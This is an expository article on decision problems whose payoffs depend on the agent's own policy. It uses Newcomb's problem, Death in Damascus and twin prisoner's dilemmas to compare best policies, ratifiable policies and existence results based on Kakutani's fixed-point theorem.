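# Decision problems where payoffs depend on the agent's own policy, and solution concepts for them

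## What does it mean for payoffs to depend on the agent's policy?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among several acts when it is unsure of their outcomes. The standard advice is to take an act with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the act's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An act is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy, written π, specifies the probability that the agent takes each act in each situation. A policy is pure if it gives one act probability 1 in every situation, and mixed otherwise.

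In a policy-dependent problem, the payoff of an act, or the situation that follows it, depends on both the act and the policy that produced it, usually because somebody has formed a view of the policy and responded to it. Most textbook problems lack this dependence. A gambler who bets on red at roulette wins or loses according to where the ball lands, whether he always bets on red or tossed a coin to pick the colour.

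*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning, and other drivers don't know which. The careful days will probably look better, since fewer accidents outweigh longer journeys. If the maker then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn this and start to cut in front of them, which lengthens the journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The experiment correctly measured careful driving under a policy of choosing at random, but the maker adopted a policy of always driving carefully.

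The standard advice runs in a circle here. To find the act with the highest expected payoff, the agent needs to know the payoffs; the payoffs depend on its policy; and its policy is the thing it is trying to choose. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, shows the circle at work with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. The transparent box holds £100. A demon who is good at predicting choices has filled the other two:

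| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely, red has the highest expected payoff, at about £103. But an agent who leans towards red should expect the demon to have predicted that, and then green pays more. If the agent leans towards green instead, the transparent box looks best. The expected payoffs change with the agent's leaning because the leaning is evidence about what the demon predicted.

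### The formal model

Bell and colleagues model such cases as a Newcomblike decision process. It has a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of acts, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. Its transition function T takes the current state, the act and the policy, and returns the next state, possibly at random. Its reward function R takes those three inputs and the next state, and returns a payoff, also possibly at random. If neither function depends on the policy, the model is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

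Two quantities matter from here on. The act value q_π(a) is the expected payoff of act a, given that the agent's policy is π. (Where there are several states, it is the expected discounted payoff of taking a in a given state and letting π choose every later act.) The policy value V(π) is the expected payoff of following π, counting the effect of π on the problem. With one decision point the two are linked by

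V(π) = the sum, over all acts a, of π(a) × q_π(a).

T and R are defined even for acts that π never takes, so q_π(a) is defined for those acts too. For such an act, it is what the agent would get by departing from π once when everyone else had prepared for π. Comparing act values therefore changes the act but holds the policy fixed, whereas comparing policy values changes both. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a machine learning paper, makes this difference visible by giving the value function two arguments, one for the policy the agent follows and one for the policy to which the environment has adapted. V(π) uses the same policy for both.

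### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

The model is named after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and nothing if it expected two-boxing.

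Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers and a predictor that responds to the policy. Let p be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. With probability p the opaque box holds 10, and otherwise it is empty; the transparent box always adds 5. So

q(one-box) = 10p

q(two-box) = 5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p.

For example, an agent that one-boxes half the time has an act value of 5 for one-boxing, an act value of 10 for two-boxing, and a policy value of 7.5. Two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing at every probability p of one-boxing, but both act values rise with p. Most of the dispute about the problem is over which of these facts should guide the choice.

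The other standard example is Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death is coming for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had the appointment all along. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. Should he stay or flee? Bell and colleagues score survival as 10 and death as 0. If p is now the probability of staying in Damascus, and Death goes there with the same probability,

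q(Damascus) = 10(1 − p)

q(Aleppo) = 10p.

Neither city is better at every p. The more likely the man is to choose one city, the more he would gain by choosing the other.

### Predicting the act and reading the policy

In most tellings of Newcomb's problem the predictor guesses the act and is right with some fixed probability. Say it is right nine times in ten, whichever act the agent takes. As Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out, one-boxing then goes with an average of $900,000 and two-boxing with $101,000. Neither figure mentions a policy. Bell and colleagues point out that this version fits an ordinary Markov decision process, provided that the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee: one simply enters the two averages as the rewards of the two acts. (Whether those averages are the right guide to choice is a separate matter, on which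 the decision theories below disagree.)

The proviso is needed because the predictor's accuracy does not stay fixed when participants randomise unpredictably. Neal imagines that half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, and always guesses the likelier act, is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor expects one-boxing, so the prediction is certain to be right if the participant ends up one-boxing and certain to be wrong if they end up two-boxing.

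Nozick avoided the difficulty by stipulating that a predictor who foresees that the agent will randomise leaves the opaque box empty. Neal finds this unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that penalises participants for using logarithms while they think. One could instead suppose that the predictor also foresees the outcome of the randomisation. One objection in *How to formalize predictors*, an online forum discussion, is that this demands too much of the predictor, which would have to anticipate every source of randomness the agent might use. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) considers a version of the Damascus story in which the man may toss a fair coin that Death cannot predict, and so has a chance of escape.

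A predictor that reads the policy needs to know only the probability of each act. Bell and colleagues think this is the more realistic assumption for computer programs, which can act at least pseudo-randomly while anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities. If the code is too complicated for that, the predictor can estimate them by running the program repeatedly and counting how often it chooses each act. If it runs the program once and predicts the same act, it predicts one-boxing with probability exactly p, which gives the formulas above. Estimating by samples also makes payoffs and transitions continuous in the policy, so that small changes to the policy change them only slightly, and whether a best policy exists can depend on this continuity.

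A predictor can read a policy perfectly and still predict acts badly. Neal cites a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which the predictor fills the box with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. Neal notes that this predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half, because when p is 1/2 the prediction and the act agree only by chance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source of error, a predictor that reads the policy with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1. It predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). At α = 1 this is p. At α = 0.5 it is one half for every policy, so the prediction no longer depends on the policy. Intermediate values give a partial dependence. With α = 0.9, for example, moving p from 0 to 1 moves the probability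 of a one-boxing prediction only from 0.1 to 0.9.

It also matters when the agent randomizes. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that if the agent draws a policy at random before each episode, the environment responds to the policy drawn, not to the distribution it was drawn from. Similarly, if a man tosses his coin before Death reads his policy, Death finds a pure policy, and finds a mixed one only if the toss is still to come.

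### Dependence functions

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe these problems differently, by listing the parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as predictors or similar agents. They call these parts dependants. A dependence function F maps the agent's policy to a policy for each dependant. Each dependant then draws its acts independently, and the acts determine the payoffs by ordinary rules. If F is the identity, the dependant always has the same policy as the agent and is in effect a copy of it.

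The twin prisoner's dilemma is the natural example. Two prisoners who reason alike must each cooperate with the other or defect, without communicating. Using the payoffs of Cooper and colleagues, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect; a lone defector gets 5 and the prisoner left cooperating gets 0. If the agent cooperates with probability p, its twin cooperates with probability F(p), and so

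q(cooperate) = 3F(p)

q(defect) = 5F(p) + 2(1 − F(p)) = 2 + 3F(p).

For an exact twin, F(p) = p, so the act values become 3p and 2 + 3p. This is Newcomb's problem again, with a constant advantage of 2 instead of Bell and colleagues' 5.

Twins need not be exact copies of each other. Cooper and colleagues describe a pair, Dorothea and Theodora, in which Theodora is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The two probabilities are equal at p = 1/2, but Theodora still cooperates with probability 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to defect, and with probability only 5/6 when Dorothea is certain to cooperate. Theodora also decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times, so F(p)² replaces F(p) in the act values. Neither sister influences the other. F represents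 what Dorothea believes about Theodora given her own policy, so a dependence function can describe a correlation as well as an influence.

### Games and ordinary decision processes

Some of these problems look like Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The car maker could be the leader and the other drivers the followers. But in game theory the follower chooses a best response, the one that maximises its own expected payoff, whereas Bell and colleagues let T and R depend on the policy in any way. They think this suits human drivers, who probably do not reason well about rare disasters such as crashes and who work with a simplified picture of how the car behaves. It also covers Newcomb's predictor, which has no payoffs to maximise. The drawback is that the model gives advice to only one agent, while game theory can address all the players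 together.

In a Markov decision process, the value of an act also depends on the agent's policy, but only because it depends on what the agent will do later. Newcomb's problem has a single decision, yet the value of each act still depends on the policy. Standard methods for Markov decision processes rely on the Bellman optimality equation, by which the value of a state under the best policy equals the highest value of any act available there. This equation depends on the agent being able to switch to a better act without changing the payoffs. Bell and colleagues note that it fails even in Newcomb's problem, and that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, which it need not do in a Markov decision process. The starting point can matter because it affects how often each state comes up, and the probabilities an agent adopts for its acts in one state can change its payoffs in another.

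### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have mostly discussed these problems as a contest between two theories of how to evaluate an act. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, conditional on the agent taking that act. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) writes this expected payoff as E(U | A = a), where U is the payoff and a is the act taken.

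An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause, and ignores what the act merely indicates about things it cannot affect. The agent chooses the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the expected payoff if an outside intervention set the act to a.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, from efficacious acts, which help bring one about. Cooperating with a twin is auspicious because it suggests that the twin is cooperating too, but it does not cause the twin to cooperate.

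Both definitions evaluate single acts and don't mention policies. Suppose an agent is certain that its policy is π, and that everyone else has responded only to π. The act it then draws from π gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT and CDT both assign the value q_π(a) to any act a that π might produce. The theories differ when the agent is unsure what its policy is, because only then can taking an act be evidence about the policy and hence about the contents of the box. If the agent instead uses EDT to choose a whole policy, as Cooper and colleagues do when they ask what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, it maximises V(π).

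## Which policy is best, and does a best policy always exist?

A best policy is a policy with the highest policy value V(π). To find one, we write V as a function of the probabilities that the agent controls and look for its highest point. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, where p is the probability of one-boxing,

V = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

V rises with p because finding the 10 more often outweighs leaving the 5 behind more often. The best policy is therefore to one-box with certainty, which is worth 10. Two-boxing with certainty is worth 5, even though two-boxing has the higher act value at every p. Whether a rational agent has to choose the best policy is a separate dispute.

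In Death in Damascus, V = 20p(1 − p). Either pure policy is worth 0, because Death will be waiting, and V peaks at 5 when the man is equally likely to choose each city. Bell and colleagues also study an asymmetric version, in which going to Aleppo pays 5 even if Death is there. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the act values are 10 − 5a for Aleppo and 10a for Damascus, so

V = a(10 − 5a) + (1 − a) × 10a = 20a − 15a².

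The expected payoff is highest at a = 2/3, where it is about 6.67. Going to Aleppo for certain is worth 5, and the even mixture is worth 6.25.

The best policy also depends on α, the accuracy with which the predictor reads the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues put 1 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. Raising p, the probability of one-boxing, from 0 to 1 changes the expected payoff V by 20α − 11. One-boxing is therefore best if α is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth 5.5. With 5 in the transparent box, the break-even accuracy would be 0.75.

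### Existence in continuous problems

A continuous problem always has a best policy. Bell and colleagues derive this from the standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. A set of policies is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. With two acts, the policies form the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends. If the end at 1 were missing, so that an agent could one-box with any probability p below 1 but never with certainty, 5 + 5p would have no maximum.

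When there are infinitely many steps, V is an infinite sum, and discounting keeps it continuous. If every payoff is at most R in absolute value, the steps after the first n contribute at most γⁿR/(1 − γ) in absolute value under any policy. This bound goes to zero as n grows, and the total discounted payoff from the first n steps depends continuously on the policy.

*Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) makes the same distinction for memoryless agents that see only part of their surroundings. Their discounted payoff is always continuous in the policy, so a best policy exists, but their long-run average payoff need not be continuous. For example, suppose a memoryless agent cannot tell two rooms apart. It starts in the first room, where it earns nothing and pressing a button moves it permanently to the second. In the second room, it earns 1 on each step that it does not press the button. If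 it presses with probability p, its long-run average is 1 − p for every p above 0. At p = 0 the average is 0, because the agent never leaves the first room. Lowering p raises the average as long as p stays above 0, so no policy is best. This example has no predictor, so problems without policy-dependent payoffs can also lack a best policy.

### Why every best policy may have to randomise

In a Markov decision process, at least one best policy is pure. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain why this holds for any agent that remembers everything it has seen and done. Such an agent could do equally well by picking a pure policy at random at the outset and sticking to it. The value of doing that is an average of the values of the pure policies, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. (For agents with limited memory the argument breaks down, and randomising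 can help even in ordinary problems.)

The argument assumes that an act pays the same whether the agent was certain to take it or chose it by chance. In Death in Damascus, however, staying is worth 0 to a man who was certain to stay and 5 to a man who decided by tossing a fair coin. V is therefore a curve that can peak between the pure policies, and here the even mixture is the only best policy.

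Dorothea, whose twin Theodora is more indecisive than she is, should randomise for a different reason. Defecting is always worth 2 more to her than cooperating, so she is never indifferent between the acts. But as Dorothea approaches certainty, Theodora responds less and less, so the final increases in Dorothea's probability of cooperating lower her expected payoff. Cooper and colleagues calculate that her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. This policy is worth about 2.19, compared with 2.08 for either pure policy.

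### Bellman's equation and the starting state

In Newcomb's problem the best policy is certain one-boxing, which is worth 10, but an agent with that policy who then took both boxes would get 15. Bellman's optimality equation requires these two values to be equal. If p is the probability of one-boxing, the policy is worth 5 + 5p and taking both boxes is worth 5 + 10p. These are equal only at p = 0, so the only policy that satisfies the equation is certain two-boxing, which is the worst policy. An algorithm that repeatedly switches to the act with the highest act value would move from the policy worth 10 to the one worth 5.

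According to Sinha and Mahajan, this kind of step-by-step planning requires the agent to have a summary of its situation that, together with its act, is enough to predict the next reward and the next summary. In a policy-dependent problem, the state and the act are not enough, because the reward also depends on what the agent might have done instead.

A loan shows how the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose a lender reads a borrower's policy and grants a loan with probability x, where x is the probability that the borrower would repay. The loan is worth 5 to the borrower and repaying costs 2. A borrower who starts by asking for the loan has V = x(5 − 2x), which is highest at x = 1. A borrower who starts with the money already in hand has V = −2x, which is highest at x = 0. (Discounting the repayment would change the numbers but not these answers.)

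One partial remedy is to let the agent remember where it started. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies agents that judge each policy by the worst transition probabilities in some set. These problems have a similar structure because the worst case depends on the policy. If the agent remembers its starting state, a single policy can be best from every known start, because it can do whatever is best for each one. This construction does not always give a policy that is best for every way of choosing the starting state at random, which is a stronger requirement.

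### Thresholds

Now suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only if p is strictly above 1/2. Then

V = 5 − 5p if p is at most 1/2

V = 15 − 5p if p is above 1/2.

When the box is full, the agent does better the more often it also takes the transparent box, so it wants the lowest p above 1/2. No such number exists, because moving p halfway towards 1/2 always improves the policy. For example, the policy is worth 12.45 at p = 0.51 and 12.495 at p = 0.501. The values approach 12.5, but no policy reaches it, because at p = 1/2 the box is empty and V is only 2.5.

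If the predictor fills the box when p is *at least* 1/2, the best policy is p = 1/2, which is worth 12.5. The forum post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) describes a predictor that requires a probability of at least 95%, and suggests one-boxing with a probability just slightly higher. If the predictor reads the policy exactly, 95% is enough, so a best policy exists.

A jump in the payoffs therefore does not by itself rule out a best policy. A maximum still exists if V at the jump is at least as high as the values it approaches from either side. Mathematicians call such a function upper semicontinuous. V can also be continuous even when the predictor's behaviour jumps. Cooper and colleagues describe a demon that poisons a bottle of wine if the agent would drink it with any positive probability. Good wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0. The act value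 of drinking falls from 1 to −100 as soon as the probability p of drinking rises above 0. But an agent with p = 0 never drinks, so V = −100p for every p, and the best policy is to abstain.

The strict threshold causes trouble because a benefit exists at every p above 1/2 but disappears at the limit, p = 1/2. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) discusses a similar case from control theory, in which two decision makers share a cost. They can bring the cost as close to 0 as they like by shrinking a quantity ε, but at ε = 0 the first can no longer send the second a number it needs.

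A perfectly sharp threshold requires a predictor that knows p exactly. If the predictor instead runs the agent's program an odd number of times and fills the box when most of the runs one-box, the expected payoff is continuous in p, so a best policy exists for any finite number of runs. With one run, the best policy is to one-box with certainty. With three runs, it is to one-box with probability of about 0.91, and with 101 runs, about 0.62, which is worth about 11.8. As the number of runs grows, the best probability approaches 1/2 and its value approaches 12.5.

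### Near-optimal policies

When no best policy exists, the usual solution is to accept a policy whose value is close to the supremum of V, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the supremum. If payoffs are bounded, such a policy exists for every ε above 0, even if the problem is not continuous. For the strict threshold, the supremum is 12.5, and with ε = 0.1, any p above 0.5 and up to 0.52 is ε-optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* uses the same definition with the maximum in place of the supremum, which makes no difference under its smoothness assumptions.

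An agent that compares only finitely many policies, as Aryal and colleagues' agent does, always finds a best one among them. With a grid of hundredths it would choose 0.51 against the strict threshold, and with a finer grid it would choose something closer to 1/2. Randomising over policies would not close the remaining gap to 12.5. If the agent draws a policy before the predictor reads it, as *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* assumes, its expected payoff is an average of values that are all below 12.5.

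Near a threshold, the policy with the smallest shortfall may be a poor choice in practice. One-boxing with probability 0.501 is worth 12.495, and with probability 0.55 it is worth 12.25. The agent gains about a quarter of a point by choosing 0.501, but loses 10 if the predictor misreads it as 0.499. Small errors matter less in continuous problems. Cooper and colleagues prove that as continuous approximations get closer to the true continuous dependence functions, the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the true one. A designer whose model of the predictor is slightly wrong will therefore still find a policy close to a best one, provided the approximation is good enough everywhere.

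### The standpoint from which an agent chooses a policy

One way to evaluate policies is to ask which one the agent would have wanted to commit to before the predictor read its policy. This is the usual reply to the objection that an agent already looking at the boxes is too late to choose a policy. The evaluation has an evidential and a causal version.

The evidential version is the V used so far, which in Newcomb's problem is 5 + 5p. The causal version is the payoff the agent would expect to result from making π its policy at that earlier moment. If the predictor has not yet read the policy, the commitment affects the prediction, and the value is again 5 + 5p. If the predictor has already finished reading it, the commitment cannot affect the prediction, and the causal value is 10g + 5(1 − p), where g is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. This value is highest at p = 0,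 whatever g is.

Cooper and colleagues extend this with a predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. At any time in the agent's life, the causal version recommends committing to two-boxing. It recommends one-boxing only if one takes a standpoint before the agent was born and imagines intervening on its genes. The evidential version recommends one-boxing from all of these standpoints. Cooper and colleagues note that the two versions agree if the standpoint is early enough for all of the dependence to be causal.

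Sjölander also makes the standpoint explicit, judging a decision theory from outside the agent by the average payoff if an intervention, such as education, made a whole population follow it. An intervention in a causal model changes only what lies downstream of it, so it again matters whether the predictions are made before or after the intervention.

The evidential version also depends on the standpoint, because it depends on what the agent already knows. A borrower who has the money already knows that the lender lent it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find one natural way to extend causal decision theory to agents that act and observe repeatedly, but two ways to extend evidential decision theory. In one, the agent treats only its next act as evidence about what it will observe next. In the other, it treats its whole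 future policy as evidence, so a plan to repay makes a loan more likely. The two extensions agree when only one decision remains.

Both evidential theories also require time consistency, meaning the policy must still select the act with the highest value at every later point. The plan to repay fails this test because, once the loan has arrived, repaying only costs the borrower money. Yet it is the best policy for a borrower who starts by asking. The best policy is judged once, from the start, and an agent that judges again later may want to abandon it.

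It is less clear how early the agent should select its policy. abramdemski considers a reasoner that selects a policy after a short computation and lets that policy use the results of a longer one. In one test case, a predictor uses the answer to a hard mathematical question in place of a coin flip. On one answer, the predictor asks the agent for money. On the other, it pays the agent, but only if the agent's policy is to hand over money when asked. Before working out the answer, the agent expects to gain from such a policy. Afterwards, an agent that is asked for money expects only to lose money by following it. A reasoner that selects its policy too late already knows the answer, while one that selects too early may have beliefs too crude to compare policies sensibly. abramdemski offers no principled way to choose the time.

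## When is a policy still right for an agent who knows it will follow it?

An agent learns something by settling on a policy. Once the man in Damascus decides to stay, he has reason to expect Death there, so leaving starts to look better. Richard Jeffrey, who set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), turned this into a test in the second edition (1983). An option is ratifiable if the agent would still judge it best after deciding on it. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, quotes Jeffrey's advice to choose what is best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen".

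Jeffrey wanted the ratifiability test to repair evidential decision theory. Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the right one (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). The test separates the decision to perform an act from the act itself. Someone who has decided to one-box can still ask what would happen if they took both boxes. Their decision is evidence that the opaque box is full, and they hold that evidence fixed while comparing the acts. Two-boxing would then bring $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Someone who has decided to two-box expects the opaque box to be empty, so they expect $1,000 from two-boxing and nothing from one-boxing, which makes two-boxing ratifiable.

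Jeffrey defined ratifiability only informally. In Skyrms's version, U(B | A) is the expected payoff of act B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it does A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The definition combines evidential and causal decision theory, because the agent treats A as evidence about the state of the world and then compares acts while holding that state fixed. Skyrms points out that one must decide which facts the agent cannot influence before applying the definition.

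An agent can also decide on an act and fail to perform it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, crossing a flooded road would save a driver time, but deciding to cross might only swamp the car. Paul Weirich and Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, avoid this complication by asking whether an act is best given that the agent performs it, as Skyrms does.

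### Ratifiable policies, strong and weak

Bell and colleagues extend the idea to policies by treating the policy as the decision and what is drawn from it as the act. A policy π is ratifiable if every act a that it gives positive probability maximizes q_π(a), the value of the act given π. In a problem with several states, this must hold in each state.

With one decision point, π is ratifiable exactly when V(π) equals the highest act value. This is because V(π) is an average of the act values, weighted by π, and an average equals its largest term only if all the weight is on terms of that size. Bellman's equation imposes the same requirement. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing with probability 1 satisfies it.

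Bell and colleagues call this condition strong ratifiability, and distinguish it from a weaker one. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the acts it takes have the same act value, even if another act would be much better. Every pure policy is weakly ratifiable, since it takes only one act in each state. One-boxing with certainty is therefore weakly ratifiable, although two-boxing would pay 5 more. The weak condition fits an agent that learns the value of acts only by trying them, since such an agent could one-box for ever without learning that two-boxing pays more. Below, "ratifiable" means strongly ratifiable.

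A coordination game shows that a problem can have several ratifiable policies. Two players each choose a or b. Both get 2 if they both choose a, both get 1 if they both choose b, and otherwise they get nothing. Suppose the opponent draws an act from the same policy as the agent, and let p be the probability of a. Then

q(a) = 2p

q(b) = 1 − p.

Act a is better if p = 1, and b is better if p = 0. At p = 1/3 the two acts have equal value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. All three policies are therefore ratifiable. The table compares them with the policies in the earlier examples, where p is the probability of one-boxing or of staying in Damascus.

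| | Ratifiable | Only weakly ratifiable | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | p = 0, worth 5 | p = 1, worth 10 | p = 1 |
| Death in Damascus | p = 1/2, worth 5 | p = 0 and p = 1, worth 0 | p = 1/2 |
| Coordination game | p = 1, worth 2; p = 0, worth 1; p = 1/3, worth 2/3 | none | p = 1 |

In the coordination game, V = 2p² + (1 − p)². The ratifiable policies include both the best policy, p = 1, and the worst, p = 1/3.

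Skyrms uses the same payoffs to show that ratifiability does not make the evidential and causal theories agree. A "nice demon" rewards the agent for acting as predicted, giving 2 for one act and 1 for the other. If the agent is certain that the demon predicts correctly, the evidential values of the acts stay at 2 and 1 as it deliberates. But an agent that has settled on the act worth 1 would expect 0 from switching. Causal decision theory then endorses an act that the evidential theory ranks lower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later conceded that ratification does not always make the two theories agree.

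### Why every continuous problem has a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous problem has a ratifiable policy. For any policy π, let B(π) be the set of policies that use only acts with the highest q_π(a). A policy π is ratifiable exactly when it belongs to B(π), which makes it a fixed point of B.

In Death in Damascus, for example, B(p) contains only the policy of staying for certain if p is below 1/2, and only the policy of fleeing for certain if p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2 both cities are equally good, so B(p) contains every policy. This makes p = 1/2 the only policy that belongs to its own set.

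Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point under four conditions. Here is how each holds when there is one decision point and finitely many acts.

1. *The set of policies is non-empty, compact and convex.* A policy for n acts is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. With two acts these lists form a line segment, and with three a triangle. Such a set is compact, and it is convex because any mixture of two policies is another policy.
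2. *B(π) is never empty.* Among finitely many acts, at least one has the highest value, and the policy of always taking that act belongs to B(π).
3. *B(π) is convex.* If two policies use only highest-valued acts, so does any mixture of them.
4. *B has a closed graph.* Take a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … that approaches π, and from each set B(πₖ) pick a policy σₖ, so that these approach some policy σ. The condition is that σ must belong to B(π). Suppose σ gives positive probability to an act a. Then so does σₖ once k is large enough, which means that a has the highest act value given πₖ. Act values are continuous in the policy, so a still has the highest act value in the limit, given π. This applies to every act that σ uses, so σ belongs to B(π).

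Kakutani's theorem then implies that some policy belongs to its own set. The argument is the same with several states, except that we pick out the highest-valued acts in each state separately. Discounting keeps the act values continuous, just as it kept V continuous.

Only the fourth step relies on the payoffs being continuous. If they are not, a ratifiable policy may not exist. For example, if Death goes to Damascus whenever p is at least 1/2 and to Aleppo otherwise, then at every p one city is better by 10, and it is never the city the man is leaning towards.

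Mixed policies matter in the first and third steps. If the man could use only the two pure policies, they would be separate points, and B would map each to the other. Mixed policies fill the gap between them. They are also the reason for using Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's, which concerns continuous functions that return a single point. The man's best response jumps from staying to fleeing as p passes 1/2, even though his payoffs change smoothly. Kakutani's theorem allows this jump because at p = 1/2 the set B(p) contains both pure policies and every mixture of them.

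The theorem gives no method for finding a ratifiable policy and does not limit how many there are. It extends beyond finite lists of probabilities. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses an infinite-dimensional version in an existence proof for programs that reason about one another.

### What mixing has to be like

Harper discusses a game, due to Skyrms, in which allowing mixed policies makes a large difference. The agent picks one of three shells and keeps whatever is under it. If the predictor expects shell 1, it puts 10 cents there and nothing elsewhere. If it expects shell 2, it puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If it expects shell 3, it puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. The only ratifiable pure policy is to take shell 1 and collect 10 cents. But if the agent can randomise, and the predictor expects each shell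 with the probability the agent gives it, then taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and either shell has an expected payoff of about $73.

An agent can follow a mixed policy without a coin or dice. Harper imagines a man in Damascus whose reasoning pushes him back to even odds whenever he leans towards one city. If something then forces him to choose, he in effect acts as the chance device himself. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* suggests that a mixed policy is a state of indecision, and that indecision can be the right result of deliberation when every definite choice would give the agent a reason to change its mind.

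Halpern gives two assumptions about randomising that together guarantee that a ratifiable option exists. The first is that a mixture of acts leads to the corresponding mixture of outcomes, so randomising has no effect of its own on outcomes. The second is that the agent's beliefs after choosing a mixture are the corresponding mixture of the beliefs it would have after choosing each act for certain, so randomising provides no evidence of its own.

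To show why the second assumption matters, Halpern describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in a red box or a blue box, whichever it expects the agent not to take. If the agent can randomise and both assumptions hold, randomising evenly between the boxes is the only ratifiable option. If the predictor instead puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise, no option is ratifiable, because an agent that randomises or is sure to take blue should take red, and an agent that is sure to take red should take blue.

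The trouble in this example comes from a jump, since the tiniest amount of randomising changes the predictor's response completely. Suppose the predictor can detect randomising only by running the agent's program twice, and puts the money in the blue box if both runs choose red, and otherwise in the red box. If r is the probability of choosing red,

q(red) = 1,000(1 − r²)

q(blue) = 1,000r².

These are equal at r ≈ 0.71, and that policy is ratifiable. With ten runs, the ratifiable policy is r ≈ 0.93. The predictor still treats randomising as a reason to favour red, so Halpern's second assumption fails, but the payoffs are continuous and the proof still holds.

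One objection to the first assumption is that randomising takes mental effort. Whether a fee for randomising matters depends on which alternatives the agent compares. Under Halpern's definition, the agent compares a mixture with every other option, including pure acts that avoid the fee. If the man in Damascus plans to use the even mixture, he would do better to pick a city and avoid the fee, so the mixture is no longer ratifiable. Under Bell and colleagues' definition, a fee that depends only on the policy lowers the value of both acts equally, so the even mixture remains ratifiable.

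### Best policies that are not ratifiable

A best policy can fail even the weak test. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with two acts, where p is the probability of the first:

q(first) = −100(p − 1/2)² + 1

q(second) = −100(p − 1/2)².

One could think of an inspector who fines the agent for straying from an even split, while the first act carries a bonus of 1. The policy value is

V = −100(p − 1/2)² + p.

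Its slope, −200(p − 1/2) + 1, is zero at p = 101/200. This is the best policy, and it is worth 0.5025. It is not even weakly ratifiable, because it takes both acts with positive probability although the first is worth exactly 1 more than the second. The only ratifiable policy is to take the first act for certain, which is worth −24. The fine is the same for both acts, so it doesn't affect which has the higher act value. Dorothea's best policy towards her indecisive twin is also not weakly ratifiable, because it too mixes acts of unequal value.

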